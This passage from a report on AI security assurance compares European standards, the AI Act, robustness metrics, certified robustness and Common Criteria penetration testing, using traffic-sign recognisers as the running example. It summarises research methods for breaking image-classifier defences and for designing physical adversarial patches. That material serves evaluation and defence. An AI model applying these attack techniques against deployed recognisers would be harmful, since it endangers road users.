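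ETSI has a separate report on test methods, TR 103 910, which the German institute Fraunhofer FOKUS helped to write. According to the institute's *ETSI publishes technical report on testing AI and ML systems*, the report contains metrics for correctness, robustness, freedom from bias and security. More metrics would give developers a wider choice of what to measure, but a buyer would still need to know which result is good enough.

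### What EN 304 223 requires on testing

EN 304 223 contains 13 principles, arranged in five stages from design to the end of a system's life. *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, from the British technology trade association techUK, traces the standard to guidelines from the British and American cybersecurity agencies and to the UK government's code of practice.

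ETSI assigns each duty to a role. If a supplier builds the road-sign recogniser and a car maker installs it, the supplier is the developer, the car maker is the system operator and the driver is an end-user. "Shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation.

| Duty | Who | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Design the system to withstand adversarial attacks, unexpected inputs and failures | developer and operator | shall |
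| Test every model and system in a security assessment before releasing it | developer | shall |
| Test the system before deployment | operator, with the developer's support | shall |
| Repeat the evaluations of a released model before using it | developer and operator | shall |
| Use independent security testers with relevant skills | developer and operator | should |
| Pass test findings on to the operator | developer | should |
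| Treat a major update as a new model and test it again | developer | should |

No road-sign recogniser could meet the first requirement if it were read literally, because no known model withstands every altered picture. An assessor has to read it as "withstand to a reasonable extent", but the standard doesn't define a reasonable extent. The testing requirements are similarly vague. A supplier could run one weak attack on ten photographs and say it had tested its model, because ETSI specifies no attacks, budgets or success rates for judging whether a test is adequate.

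The recommendations, rather than the requirements, would do most to make a test result believable to outsiders. A supplier can comply without hiring an independent tester. It is also unclear whether a supplier must retest a model after retraining it. Retesting after a major update is only recommended, but developers must test every model they release, which arguably includes a retrained one.

Under the ETSI standard, a developer that finds a security threat it can't resolve has to inform the operator, who has to tell end-users. A car maker that applied the standard would therefore have to tell drivers that an adversarial patch may cause the car to misread a sign, but it wouldn't have to tell pedestrians, who are not end-users. AIC4 has no such requirement, since its reports go to business customers. ETSI also requires developers and operators to publish a policy for reporting vulnerabilities,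 but not their test results.

### The missing method for judging compliance

ETSI refers readers of EN 304 223 to TS 104 216 for guidance on evaluating systems against the standard's provisions. In January 2026, a month after the standard came out, techUK described TS 104 216 as still in development.

Until ETSI supplies a common method, two assessors could reach opposite verdicts on the same recogniser and justify both from the text of EN 304 223. One might pass it after reading the supplier's test plan and finding that the supplier followed it. The other might stick a patch on a real sign, see the recogniser fail and conclude that it doesn't withstand adversarial attacks. To prevent this, TS 104 216 would have to specify whether the assessor attacks the product or only reviews documents, which attacks count, and how many successful attacks are too many. A method that required only a document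 review would bring EN 304 223 close to an AIC4 audit.

ETSI (2026) has published TS 104 008, a specification for continuous, automated conformity assessment, arguing that audits at a single point in time are no longer enough for systems that change. This would suit a recogniser that its supplier retrains every month, because a computer can repeat a fixed set of attacks on each version overnight. Someone would still have to add new attacks to the set, or the recogniser would keep passing even if newer attacks could fool it.

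### The AI Act's duty to resist attacks

ETSI's standard is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is binding. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Providers, the Act's term for those who develop a system and put it on the market, must make it resilient against outsiders who try to alter its use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, they must also take measures against adversarial examples and manipulated training data.

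The Act uses "robustness" differently from machine-learning researchers. In Article 15, the word mainly concerns errors, faults and inconsistencies, such as those caused by a dirty lens, while protection against adversarial examples comes under cybersecurity. A provider that cites a robust accuracy of 61% is therefore giving evidence on the Act's cybersecurity requirement.

The Act gives no figure for an "appropriate" level, but it requires providers to state in the instructions for use the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity against which they tested the system. An organisation using the system can compare these levels with its own needs, although each provider may have tested differently.

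The Act lists face recognition systems that identify people at a distance as high-risk, but not those that only verify a claimed identity, as a phone does. Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* reports that an amendment has delayed the requirements for listed uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The British Standards Institution already offers an assessment of such systems that covers the provider's documents, its quality management and, where applicable, the model and its data. The assessment is a pilot to help providers prepare, because the institution is not yet designated to issue certificates under the Act.

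### Two routes to a presumption of conformity

A provider can show compliance in any suitable way, but authorities presume that a system complies if it follows a harmonised standard or has a certificate or statement of conformity from an EU cybersecurity scheme. A harmonised standard is a European standard that the Commission has requested. The reference of the standard or scheme must be published in the EU's Official Journal. The presumption extends only to the requirements that the standard, certificate or statement covers, and anyone who disputes it has to show why.

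If EUCC served as such a scheme, the limit on coverage would apply to Common Criteria certificates. A certificate for a face scanner or sign recogniser whose security target excluded adversarial patches could support a presumption about the protection of the model's weights but not about patches. An authority would have to read the security target to see what the presumption covers.

EN 304 223 doesn't confer a presumption of conformity with the EU AI Act merely by being a European Standard. The Commission asked two other standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards for the Act. ETSI (2025) has mapped the Act to its own programme of work, but companies that apply EN 304 223 still have to show separately that they comply with the Act.

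The CEN-CENELEC cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, was still a draft in May 2026. CLR Labs based its proposed protection profile on the draft's binding annex of AI-specific assets. Like that profile, the standard would need limits and test methods before claims about patches could be compared.

Quality management standards are further along. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reports that on 19 October 2026 the Commission announced the Official Journal reference for EN 18286, a standard on quality management for high-risk AI. One reason this kind of standard is easier to finish may be that an auditor can check whether a company has a procedure for testing its models without deciding how well the models must perform.

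In a 2023 study of standards for the cybersecurity of AI, ENISA concluded that general standards on information security and quality management could reduce many of the risks if companies had guidance on applying them to AI, and that some subjects were still too immature for full standardisation. AESIA, Spain's agency for supervising AI, has published a non-binding guide to conformity assessment for use until the harmonised standards are ready.

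Outsiders also have trouble following how these standards are developed. In the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), a notice of 27 November, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho calls on the Commission to make the process more transparent. To learn why a standard sets a particular limit for successful patches, or none at all, a reader would need access to the drafters' discussions.

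### Why the duty largely bypasses cars

For AI in many regulated products, the AI Act uses the conformity assessment prescribed by the law covering that product. Jacobs and colleagues criticise this reliance in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* because the resulting risk classification doesn't adequately account for AI-specific risks. They also question whether some of the procedures suit AI systems at all.

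The Act exempts AI in vehicles covered by EU type-approval law from most of its provisions, including Article 15. Instead, it amended the vehicle regulations so that the Commission must consider the requirements for high-risk AI when it adopts detailed rules on AI safety components. The duty to resist adversarial examples can therefore apply to car makers only through future vehicle rules. Until then, UN Regulation No. 155 governs attacks on cars, under which manufacturers themselves assess the risk of an adversarial patch.

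A harmonised standard such as a finished prEN 18282 would likewise give a car maker no presumption of conformity in type approval, though the maker could still use it as a source of good practice. However, if the supplier sold the same network to a road authority as a safety component for managing traffic, which the Act lists as a high-risk use, the supplier would have to meet Article 15 from December 2027.

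## What robustness metrics measure and where they fail

A provider that must state its image recogniser's level of cybersecurity under the AI Act usually has a robust accuracy figure available. Robust accuracy is precisely defined, but nobody can compute its exact value for a large network. Developers therefore report estimates, and many published estimates have turned out to be far too high.

### Robust accuracy and the smallest successful change

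Every test photograph has a smallest successful perturbation, the least change that makes the recogniser misread it:

d(x) = the smallest size of δ for which f(x + δ) ≠ y

As before, f is the recogniser, x the photograph, y its true label and δ the attacker's change. If the recogniser misreads the photograph anyway, d(x) is 0. Robust accuracy at a perturbation budget ε follows from these distances:

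robust accuracy(ε) = number of photographs with d(x) > ε ÷ number of photographs

The remaining share is the attack success rate. Some attack programs look for any change within a fixed budget that causes a misreading, and others look for the smallest change that does. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) point out in *AttackBench* that researchers usually judge the first kind by success rate and the second by the median size of the change, so their results are hard to compare.

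Testing at a single budget can also hide differences between recognisers. Suppose that two recognisers are each tested on the same number of photographs, five. The smallest successful changes, in steps on a brightness scale from 0 to 255, are 0, 3, 6, 11 and 20 for recogniser A, and 7 on every photograph for recogniser B.

| Budget | 0 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy of A | 80% | 60% | 40% | 20% |
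| Robust accuracy of B | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

B's developer would prefer to report the result at a budget of 4, and A's developer the result at a budget of 8. A buyer who sees the whole row can't be misled by this choice, and the row takes little work to produce once the distances are known.

The size of a change also needs a definition. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single colour value, L0 is the number of values changed, and L2 is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A recogniser can do well under one norm and badly under another. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, note that training on L∞ attacks alone gives only limited protection against changes measured in other ways.

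### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

If an attack program finds a change that makes the model misread a photograph, the model is vulnerable on that photograph. If it finds none, there may be none, or the program may have missed one. In the earlier example, the 390 misread photographs are certain failures, but a stronger attack might also succeed on some of the other 610. The model's robust accuracy on this test set is therefore at most 61%.

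Adding a second attack can lower the upper bound on robust accuracy but never raise it. Suppose the recogniser originally read 960 of 1,000 photographs correctly, and the first attack fooled it on 350 of those. A second attack fools it on 320, including 200 that the first had already caused it to misread. Together the attacks succeed on 470, leaving 490 correct readings, or 49% of the full set. Although the second attack is weaker, it lowers the bound by 12 points because it succeeds on 120 photographs where the first failed.

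### Published defences that failed

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2018. All were claimed to withstand white-box attacks, but none had a mathematical proof. Seven relied on what the team calls obfuscated gradients, meaning they made the gradient useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples. The team broke six of the seven completely and one partly.

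One of the six, thermometer encoding, turns each colour value into a row of ones and zeros that fills up like a thermometer. The encoding changes in jumps, so an attacker has no gradient to follow. Athalye and colleagues ran the picture through the defence as usual but calculated the gradient as if the encoding changed smoothly. For defences that alter the picture at random, they averaged the gradient over many random draws.

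In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues tested thirteen recent defences from three leading conferences and circumvented all of them. By then, nearly all researchers who proposed a defence also tried adaptive attacks against it, but in many of these thirteen cases they had reused an attack designed for a different defence.

The worst case was k-Winners-Take-All, which keeps only the strongest activations in each layer and so makes the recogniser's output jump erratically. Its inventors had tested it with 20 to 40 attack steps. Tramèr and colleagues used 100 steps and averaged the gradient over 20,000 noisy copies of the picture per step, for a total of two million evaluations per picture. The resulting robust accuracy doesn't show how much effort the attack took.

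| Defence | Accuracy under attack, as first reported | After a stronger attack |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
| PixelDefend, which cleans the picture with a generative model | 46% | 9% |
| Random resizing and padding | 32.8% | 0% |
| k-Winners-Take-All with adversarial training | 50.0% | 0.16% |

The rows use different test pictures and budgets, so only the drop within a row is meaningful. Some claims held up. Athalye and colleagues could not disprove the 47% figure for plain adversarial training at a budget of 8 brightness steps, and a later attack lowered it by only three percentage points.

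Athalye and colleagues also list five warning signs of obfuscated gradients:

- a one-step attack does better than one with many steps
- a black-box attack does better than a white-box attack
- an attack with no limit on the change still fails on some pictures
- random guessing finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed
- a larger budget doesn't raise the success rate

An auditor can treat any of the five signs as a reason to reject a figure, but their absence is not a reason to accept it. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers had begun to treat the absence of the signs as proof that gradients are not obfuscated, although the signs don't cover every case.

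### AutoAttack, a fixed suite of attacks

When developers tune the attack themselves, a high robust accuracy may only mean that they tuned it badly. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) proposed AutoAttack, a set of four attacks with fixed settings. Two are versions of the many-step attack PGD that adjust their own step size. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest successful change, and the fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. The recogniser fails on a picture if any of the four attacks succeeds.

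The two versions of PGD differ in their loss. The usual loss flattens out when a network is extremely confident in its label, and its gradient then rounds to zero. Croce and Hein designed a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the network's scores. On one network, robust accuracy was 79.67% under the attack with the usual loss and 41.16% under the attack with the new loss.

AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than originally reported for 48 of 49 non-randomised networks from recent papers. The drop exceeded 10 points for 13 networks and 30 points for 8 of those. Robust accuracy fell from 64.25% to 0% for one network that recognises handwritten digits. Of nine networks that do use randomness, seven lost more than 10 points.

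Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack, a fixed suite of attacks, as the minimum test for any new defence. Tramèr and colleagues argue that it can't be more than a minimum, because each defence needs its own adaptive attack and these can't be automated. Results for K-Winners-Take-All illustrate both positions. Croce and Hein tested a network with this defence, which had a reported robust accuracy of 52.4%. Within the suite, FAB had no effect, but Square Attack reduced robust accuracy to 20.44%, and the full suite reduced it to 18.50%. AutoAttack therefore showed that the reported figure was too high, but a tailored attack reduced a similar network's robust accuracy almost to zero.

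AutoAttack remains in wide use and, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026), is still the standard tool of RobustBench, the reference benchmark for adversarial robustness. *Auto-ART* (2026), a literature review and testing tool, nevertheless calls the question of reliable evaluation "contested and evolving" and describes two later challenges. Li and colleagues found that TRADES, a well-established training method, can also mask gradients under certain settings. Kassis and colleagues re-examined diffusion purification, in which a generative model cleans each picture before the recogniser classifies it. Earlier tests had made this defence look better than it was because they cleaned each picture only once and used flawed gradients. The defence still failed when several copies of a picture were cleaned and classified, combining the labels by vote.

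### How reliable the attack programs are

Cinà and colleagues compared 102 implementations of 20 gradient-based attacks, collected from six software libraries and from the attacks' inventors. They ran them against nine networks and allowed each implementation 2,000 passes through the network per picture. For every picture, they recorded the smallest successful change that any implementation found. An implementation that always matched this best result would score 100%.

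Implementations of the same attack got very different scores. On small pictures under one norm, the inventors' version of APGD, the self-adjusting PGD in AutoAttack, scored 90.9%, while the version in the library ART scored about 26%. By default, ART restarts the attack five times and so uses up its passes early. On larger pictures under two other norms, the inventors' version scored only 36.2% and 39.1%, while the version in the library AdvLib, which uses a different loss by default, scored 95.9% and 97%. Using the original code would therefore not always have given the best score.

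The team also found outright errors, including programs that crash on certain pictures. Under one norm, one implementation fooled the networks on only 38% of the small pictures, even with no limit on the size of the change. That must be a fault, since an attacker without a limit could replace the whole picture.

A developer could get a high robust accuracy for a weak network by choosing a poor implementation of the attack, even by accident. Two laboratories that both report "robust accuracy under APGD" may have run quite different tests. To make the figure repeatable, a report needs to name the library and its version, the loss, the number of restarts and the number of passes. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) describes robustness evaluations as particularly sensitive to attack settings and implementation details.

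*Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025), a follow-up to AttackBench, says that such inconsistencies can "create a false sense of security". An evaluator could use its online leaderboard of rankings to choose an attack program. But AttackBench covers only gradient-based attacks on digital images, and its best result is only the best among the tested programs, so a score of 100% wouldn't prove that no smaller change exists.

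### Certified robustness

A proof that no change within the budget can alter a photograph's label also holds against attacks that appear later. Certified accuracy is the share of photographs that have both such a proof and a correct label. It is a lower bound on the true robust accuracy, whereas accuracy measured under attack is an upper bound.

Exact methods determine whether a successful change exists for each photograph. Conservative methods either prove that none exists or give no answer, and they give no answer for some safe photographs. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, wrote that nobody had shown exact methods to work on networks with more than about 100,000 activations, a small number for an image recogniser.

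For a small network, the two bounds on robust accuracy can be close. The most robust digit recogniser in Croce and Hein's comparison has a proven lower bound of 93.32%, and AutoAttack gives an upper bound of 93.96%, a gap of 0.64 points. The developers' own attack had given 96.38%, which overstated robust accuracy by at least 2.4 points.

Randomised smoothing, the method of Cohen and colleagues, works with networks of any size because it treats the network as a black box. The smoothed recogniser adds random noise to a photograph many times, shows every noisy copy to the network and returns the most frequent label. If an attacker changes the photograph slightly, the collection of noisy copies hardly changes, so the vote can't shift much. The label is safe against any change smaller than the certified radius R, measured in the L2 norm:

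R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here σ is the strength of the noise, p_A is a lower limit on the share of copies that get the winning label, and p_B is an upper limit on the share for any other label. Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations.

Take a photograph of a stop sign, with colour values on a scale from 0 to 1 and noise of strength σ = 0.5:

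1. The tester makes 100 noisy copies to find the likely winner, which is "stop".
2. The tester makes 100,000 new copies, and the network reads 99,000 of them as "stop".
3. The true share might be slightly below 99%. With 99.9% confidence it is at least 98.9%, so p_A = 0.989.
4. All other labels together get at most 1.1%, so p_B = 0.011.
5. Φ⁻¹(0.989) is 2.29 and Φ⁻¹(0.011) is −2.29, so R = 0.25 × 4.58 ≈ 1.15.

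Within that radius, an attacker could change 1,000 colour values by about 9 of the 255 brightness steps each, and the smoothed recogniser would still answer "stop". If all 100,000 copies had been "stop", the radius would have been about 1.9. A larger radius needs more copies or stronger noise, and stronger noise makes the recogniser worse at its ordinary job. The results of Cohen and colleagues on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, show this trade-off:

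| Certified radius | Certified accuracy | Ordinary accuracy of the same recogniser |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

The certificate applies to the smoothed recogniser, so the car would have to run that instead of the bare network. With 100 noisy copies, each ImageNet prediction took 0.15 seconds on 2019 hardware, during which a car at 30 miles per hour travels two metres. The smoothed recogniser also gave no answer for 12% of the pictures. Certifying took 110 seconds per picture, or about 31 hours for 1,000 pictures.

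A certificate guarantees only that the label stays the same for pictures near the one the recogniser was shown, not that the label is right. The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) describes an attack by Ghiasi and colleagues that exploits this. They changed pictures by more than the certified amount, but in a way that people don't notice, and the altered pictures got certificates for the wrong label. A tester who knows the true labels can discount such cases, but a car on the road has no true labels to check against.

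### What ISO/IEC 24029 standardises

The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers how to assess the robustness of neural networks. Part 1, an overview published as a technical report (ISO/IEC, 2021), sorts the methods into statistical ones, which calculate performance measures on test data; formal ones, which use proofs; and empirical ones, such as field trials. One goal of the formal methods is to find the "maximum stable space", the region around an input in which the output stays the same. A certified radius is one way to describe such a region.

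Part 2, an international standard from ISO/IEC (2023), covers how to select, apply and manage formal methods. A formal method can produce a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result, and these outcomes closely resemble the Common Criteria verdicts of pass, fail and inconclusive. Inconclusive results are likely to be common for large networks, because a conservative method may give no answer even for a photograph that is safe. A protection profile that required a formal proof would therefore also have to specify what happens when the result is inconclusive.

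Part 3, which ISO/IEC lists as a draft on which voting has closed, is to do the same for statistical methods. Its introduction describes these methods as a complement to proofs because they can explore a wider range of conditions. For example, a proof might cover every tiny change to one photograph, while a statistical test covers fog, glare and worn paint on thousands of photographs without proving anything about any of them.

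All three parts are about method, so a supplier could follow them and still choose its own budget, test photographs and acceptable result, as it could under ETSI's standard or AIC4. They would help an outsider, though, because two suppliers that follow the same method at least have to make the same kinds of choices.

### The BSI and LatticeFlow study of traffic signs

Germany's BSI and LatticeFlow, a Swiss company that tests AI systems, studied traffic-sign recognition in *Robustness testing of AI systems* (Berghoff, Bielik and colleagues, 2021). They trained two networks using a public dataset of 43 types of German traffic sign, with 39,209 training photographs and 12,630 test photographs. The first network, pretrained on a large general image collection, had an ordinary accuracy of 99.0%. The second, a smaller network trained only on signs, had 97.4%.

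The team then tested properties such as "the label stays correct for every rotation of up to 15 degrees". The robustness score is the share of photographs for which a property holds, counting only those the network originally classified correctly, whereas robust accuracy is a share of all photographs. The earlier robust accuracy of 61% would become a robustness score of 63.5%, because the denominator would be the 960 photographs originally classified correctly. An auditor who compares two suppliers has to check which denominator each one used.

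| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Random noise, rotation, uniform changes of brightness and hue | scores of at least 93.9% for both networks |
| Changes to a few pixels (L0) | the smaller network failed on more than a third of the photographs |
| Small changes to all pixels (L∞) | about half of the photographs robust for the smaller network, almost none for the pre-trained one |
| Brightness that varies across the picture | much lower scores than for uniform brightness |
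| One sticker of varying size, position and angle | very low scores for both |

The network with the higher ordinary accuracy did far worse against small changes to all pixels. A buyer choosing by accuracy alone would have picked the network that was easier to attack digitally.

Both networks did well on rotation and uniform brightness. They had trained on photographs rotated by up to 15 degrees and varied in brightness, and Berghoff and colleagues think this explains part of the pattern. An auditor should therefore ask which changes the developer used in training and include others in the test. The sticker test is a good example, because stickers are common on signs in cities and neither network had trained on them.

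Combining changes to the image made the results worse. The reported scores were 94.7% for shifting the sign within the picture and 93.0% for scaling it. If the two kinds of failure were independent, about 88% of the photographs should pass both tests. The measured score for the combination was 85.5%, because some photographs passed each test separately but failed when both changes were applied together. A test plan that covers each weather condition separately can miss such failures, and difficulties on real roads rarely occur one at a time.

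A single score also doesn't show where the failures are. The team looked at the photographs the model got wrong and found clusters, such as signs in direct sunlight or in very low light. This is more useful to a car maker than the score, because the company can collect more training photographs of such scenes.

Berghoff and colleagues trained their networks with few resources and expect those of car makers to be more robust on average. Most of their tests model natural conditions. They expect specialised attacks to lower the scores further and consider such attacks much harder to defend against than sunlight. They want standard test criteria for both random and deliberate changes, with compulsory checks for uses where safety or security is at stake.

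### Physical attacks and the pixel budget

A pixel budget that lets each colour value change by at most 8 steps is a poor model of a roadside attacker. It allows faint changes to every pixel, including those showing the sky behind the sign, which nobody can make with a sticker. It also rules out the sticker itself, because a black patch on a red sign changes some colour values by far more than 8 steps.

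The stop-sign example shows how large the mismatch is. Suppose a sticker covers 2,500 pixels of the photograph, or 7,500 colour values. The certified radius of 1.15 allows an average change of only about 3 steps per value. A sticker that changes each value by 100 steps has an L2 size of about 34, roughly thirty times the radius. To certify against it with 100,000 copies, the tester would need noise about nine times as strong as the full range from black to white, which would make any sign unrecognisable.

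The L0 norm comes closer to describing a sticker, since it limits how many values the attacker may change but not by how much. However, the attacker can scatter those changes over the whole picture, whereas a sticker covers one connected area. A recogniser might therefore fail the L0 test and still withstand every sticker of the same size.

Researchers who prefer metrics can reply that the definition of robust accuracy does not require a pixel budget. The tester can replace the budget with a physically modelled perturbation set, which contains the changes an attacker could make to the real object, as the camera would see them. The sticker, rotation and uneven-brightness tests by Berghoff and colleagues are simple versions of this. For an adversarial patch, the set would contain every printable pattern up to a given size, and a program would draw each pattern onto the sign at different distances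 and angles and in different light.

The formula then has to reflect what the attacker controls. Someone who sticks a patch on a sign chooses the pattern once and can't change it when it starts to rain:

patch robust accuracy = the lowest value, over all permitted patches, of the average accuracy across photographs and conditions

Suppose that the attacker has two patches and that noon, dusk and rain are equally common:

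| Accuracy with the patch | Noon | Dusk | Rain | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch 1 | 40% | 90% | 80% | 70% |
| Patch 2 | 85% | 55% | 70% | 70% |
| Worse patch for each condition | 40% | 55% | 70% | 55% |

The patch robust accuracy is 70%. AutoAttack's rule, which counts the best attack on each picture separately, would give 55%. That rule suits a digital attacker, who can prepare a new change for every picture, but it overstates the risk from a sticker. The 70% average does not show that accuracy falls to 40% at noon, which matters if the sign stands outside a school that closes at lunchtime.

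The tester can search for the most damaging patch by averaging the gradient over many simulated views, as Athalye and colleagues did for randomised defences. The result is again an upper bound on robustness, because a better search might find a more damaging patch.

Lower bounds are much harder to get for such sets. Berghoff and colleagues wrote in 2021 that most formal methods handled only pixel changes and that proving robustness even to rotations was very difficult. The guarantee from Cohen and colleagues covers only changes within an L2 radius, although they suspected that other kinds of noise would protect against other sets of changes. A sticker test can therefore usually show that a recogniser is weak, but seldom that it is robust.

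The simulation may also be wrong, because printers can't reproduce every colour and lenses blur fine detail. Simulated patches that are too sharp or too bright may make the robust accuracy too low, while leaving out a condition that helps the attacker may make it too high. A laboratory can check this by printing some of the patches, photographing them on real signs and comparing the results with the simulation. The perturbation set would also have to include the car's memory for signs, which greatly changed the calculated success rates in Wang and colleagues' work.

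## Penetration tests and metrics compared as verifiable claims

A tester who prints simulated patches and photographs them on real signs is already doing part of a penetration test. But a penetration test gives an outsider either a working attack or a record of failed attempts to check, while a metric gives a percentage. The four questions apply to all of these: whether someone set the pass mark before the test, whether a second laboratory would reach the same verdict, which attacks the claim covers, and whether it holds once attacks improve.

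The penetration test does better on the first question because the security target fixes the pass mark in advance. Metrics could easily match this if a protection profile set a minimum robust accuracy, much as the biometric community set a limit on accepted fakes. The other three questions are harder for both approaches.

### Replaying an attack and recomputing a percentage

An evaluator who finds a patch that makes the car misclassify a stop sign as a speed limit can hand over the print file. The developer, the certification body or a rival laboratory can then print the patch, stick it on a sign and drive past. They don't have to trust the evaluator's skill or know how the patch was found. They may still dispute the score, which depends on a judgement about effort.

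Some attacks are easier to check than others. ROCA, published in 2017, is a flaw in how certain Infineon chips generated RSA keys. Users could detect an affected product from statistical properties of its public keys (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023, *sec-certs*). EUCLEAK, published in 2024, requires a specialist laboratory because the attacker has to measure faint electromagnetic signals from the chip. The security firm NCC Group began work on duplicating it in late 2024 after a request (Kondziela, 2025, *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks*). An adversarial patch is closer to ROCA, since anyone with a printer and the right car can try it.

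A metric is even easier to repeat, because a second tester needs only the same network, photographs and attack code, not a car or a test road. The result covers thousands of photographs, and a buyer can compare two suppliers tested in the same way. A certified bound also covers future attacks that stay within the set of changes it was calculated for.

However, a second laboratory that runs the same faulty code as the first will get the same wrong figure. *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications* (2020) warns that testers have often applied white-box attacks wrongly, and recommends additional tests to check that the attack was working properly.

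Penetration tests and robustness metrics are equally convincing when they reveal a weakness. Others can replay each attack that made a recogniser misread a photograph, so a robust accuracy of 5% is solid evidence against the recogniser. But neither a robust accuracy of 95% nor a penetration test that found nothing rules out that a better attack would have succeeded. The useful comparison is therefore between these last two results.

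### When the evaluator finds nothing

Patel (2026) sorts the failures of Common Criteria evaluations into nine classes, drawing on public records and experience as an evaluator at an accredited American laboratory. The evaluation method prescribes functional tests step by step, but for vulnerability analysis it can only prescribe a process of searching public sources, forming hypotheses and testing them. No task in the method requires the evaluator to find an unknown flaw. The depth of the search therefore depends on the evaluator's skill, curiosity and remaining time. The vendor also chooses and pays the laboratory, so the laboratory has little commercial reason to keep looking.

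One of Patel's examples is a certified device for entering bank PINs. Researchers defeated it by cutting a small hole in the case and hooking a paperclip onto an internal communication line. The laboratory that evaluated the device had not considered such a cheap attack.

A failed attack is also harder to document than a successful one. Patel describes a tester who enters a wrong password over an encrypted connection. The recorded traffic shows an encrypted exchange and a closed connection, but not the reason for the refusal, so a reader has to rely partly on the tester's notes.

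The same problem arises with patches. If a car reads a patched stop sign correctly, the network may have resisted the attack, or the printer may have spoiled the colours. A laboratory can rule out a printing fault with a control. It uses the same method and printer to make a patch for an undefended public detector, then checks that this patch works on the same road. Without the control, a reader of the test record cannot tell whether the product was robust or the laboratory was careless.

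Patel also finds that evaluators test most thoroughly where the product makes testing easy, and that the certificate doesn't show this. A road-sign recogniser, for example, would be easiest to test in a dry car park on a sunny afternoon.

A human evaluator can try attacks that are not on any list, as Tramèr and colleagues did when they tailored attacks to particular defences. For instance, an evaluator with the design documents could notice that the car's sign memory accepts a reading after a tenth of a second, and design a patch that works for just that long. A fixed suite of attacks would miss this weakness. If an excellent laboratory searches for an attack and finds none, that is therefore better evidence of robustness than a high score against a fixed suite, but an outsider can rarely tell how good the search was.

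Evaluation may become harder as products grow more complex. According to the abstract of the Italian agency's ICCC talk, manufacturers who use AI in development are creating products that human evaluators struggle to understand with the resources of a normal evaluation.

Patel's account draws on one evaluator's experience at one laboratory between 2019 and 2021 and gives no frequencies. Patel worked mostly on cryptographic testing and says that vulnerability analysis is the class furthest from that work. The account also focuses on the American scheme, whose evaluations assume only a Basic attacker, so its criticism of shallow searches may not apply equally to European smart-card laboratories.

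### Certified chips that researchers later broke

Smart-card chips undergo some of the most demanding penetration tests in the Common Criteria, but researchers have still broken some of the chips. The ROCA vulnerability let an attacker calculate a private key from the public key alone. Patel notes that the affected chips had been certified at high assurance levels as resistant to attackers with High attack potential.

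EUCLEAK lets an attacker with access to a security key extract its secret signing key and clone the device. The discoverers estimate that the flaw had existed for more than 14 years. They count about 80 evaluations at AVA_VAN level 4 or 5 of the affected chips and library between 2010 and 2024, and almost 30 certificate maintenances, in a passage quoted in a reader comment on Schneier on Security's *YubiKey Side-Channel Attack* (2024).

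The eighty passes are weaker evidence than their number suggests because the evaluations were not independent. They covered related products with the same library, and evaluators who share a list of known attacks will tend to miss the same flaw. If each laboratory independently had a 50% chance of finding a flaw, at least one of the eighty would almost certainly find it, but if they all use the same methods, the eightieth evaluation adds very little. A buyer told that many laboratories have tested a road-sign recogniser should ask whether they tried different attacks.

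Neither case proves that the evaluators broke the rules or scored an attack wrongly. An attack that took experts years of research could have scored above the High band when they found it and much lower once they published it.

Governments also struggled to find out whether ROCA affected their products. Janovsky and colleagues describe how Estonia, whose identity cards used a vulnerable chip, was informed only in early September 2017, shortly before municipal elections in which people could vote online with those cards. An Austrian health-service provider had sent EU members a memo in June, but it named two other products. The Estonian card used a different certified chip with the same cryptographic library. Two car makers that bought the same recogniser from one supplier would similarly need to know that an adversarial patch that works on one car may also work on the other.

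### Certificates and later vulnerabilities

Two famous failures are too few to show how often certified products turn out to be vulnerable. Janovsky and colleagues collected 5,356 Common Criteria certificates, of which 1,631 were active. Their program matched product names with the US National Vulnerability Database, the main public catalogue of software flaws. It found at least one listed flaw for 362 certificates, or about 7%, and 3,114 flaws in total. About 59% of these appeared in the database after the product was certified, and the rest before.

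The 7% could be too high or too low. In a manual check, 89% of the program's product matches were correct. Not every flaw gets into the database, so the true number may be higher. But the program treats the whole product as certified even if the security target covers only part of it, so some of the flaws may lie outside the evaluated part.

The researchers also tested whether products that had passed stricter requirements had fewer problems, using a rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship. The AVA_VAN level had a correlation of −0.08 with the number of flaws and −0.34 with their average severity. Products that had undergone more demanding vulnerability analysis had almost as many listed flaws, but these tended to be less serious. This is the best available evidence that evaluators' work is associated with better security, but it doesn't prove that the testing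 caused the difference. Products at higher levels may be smaller or attract less attention from security researchers.

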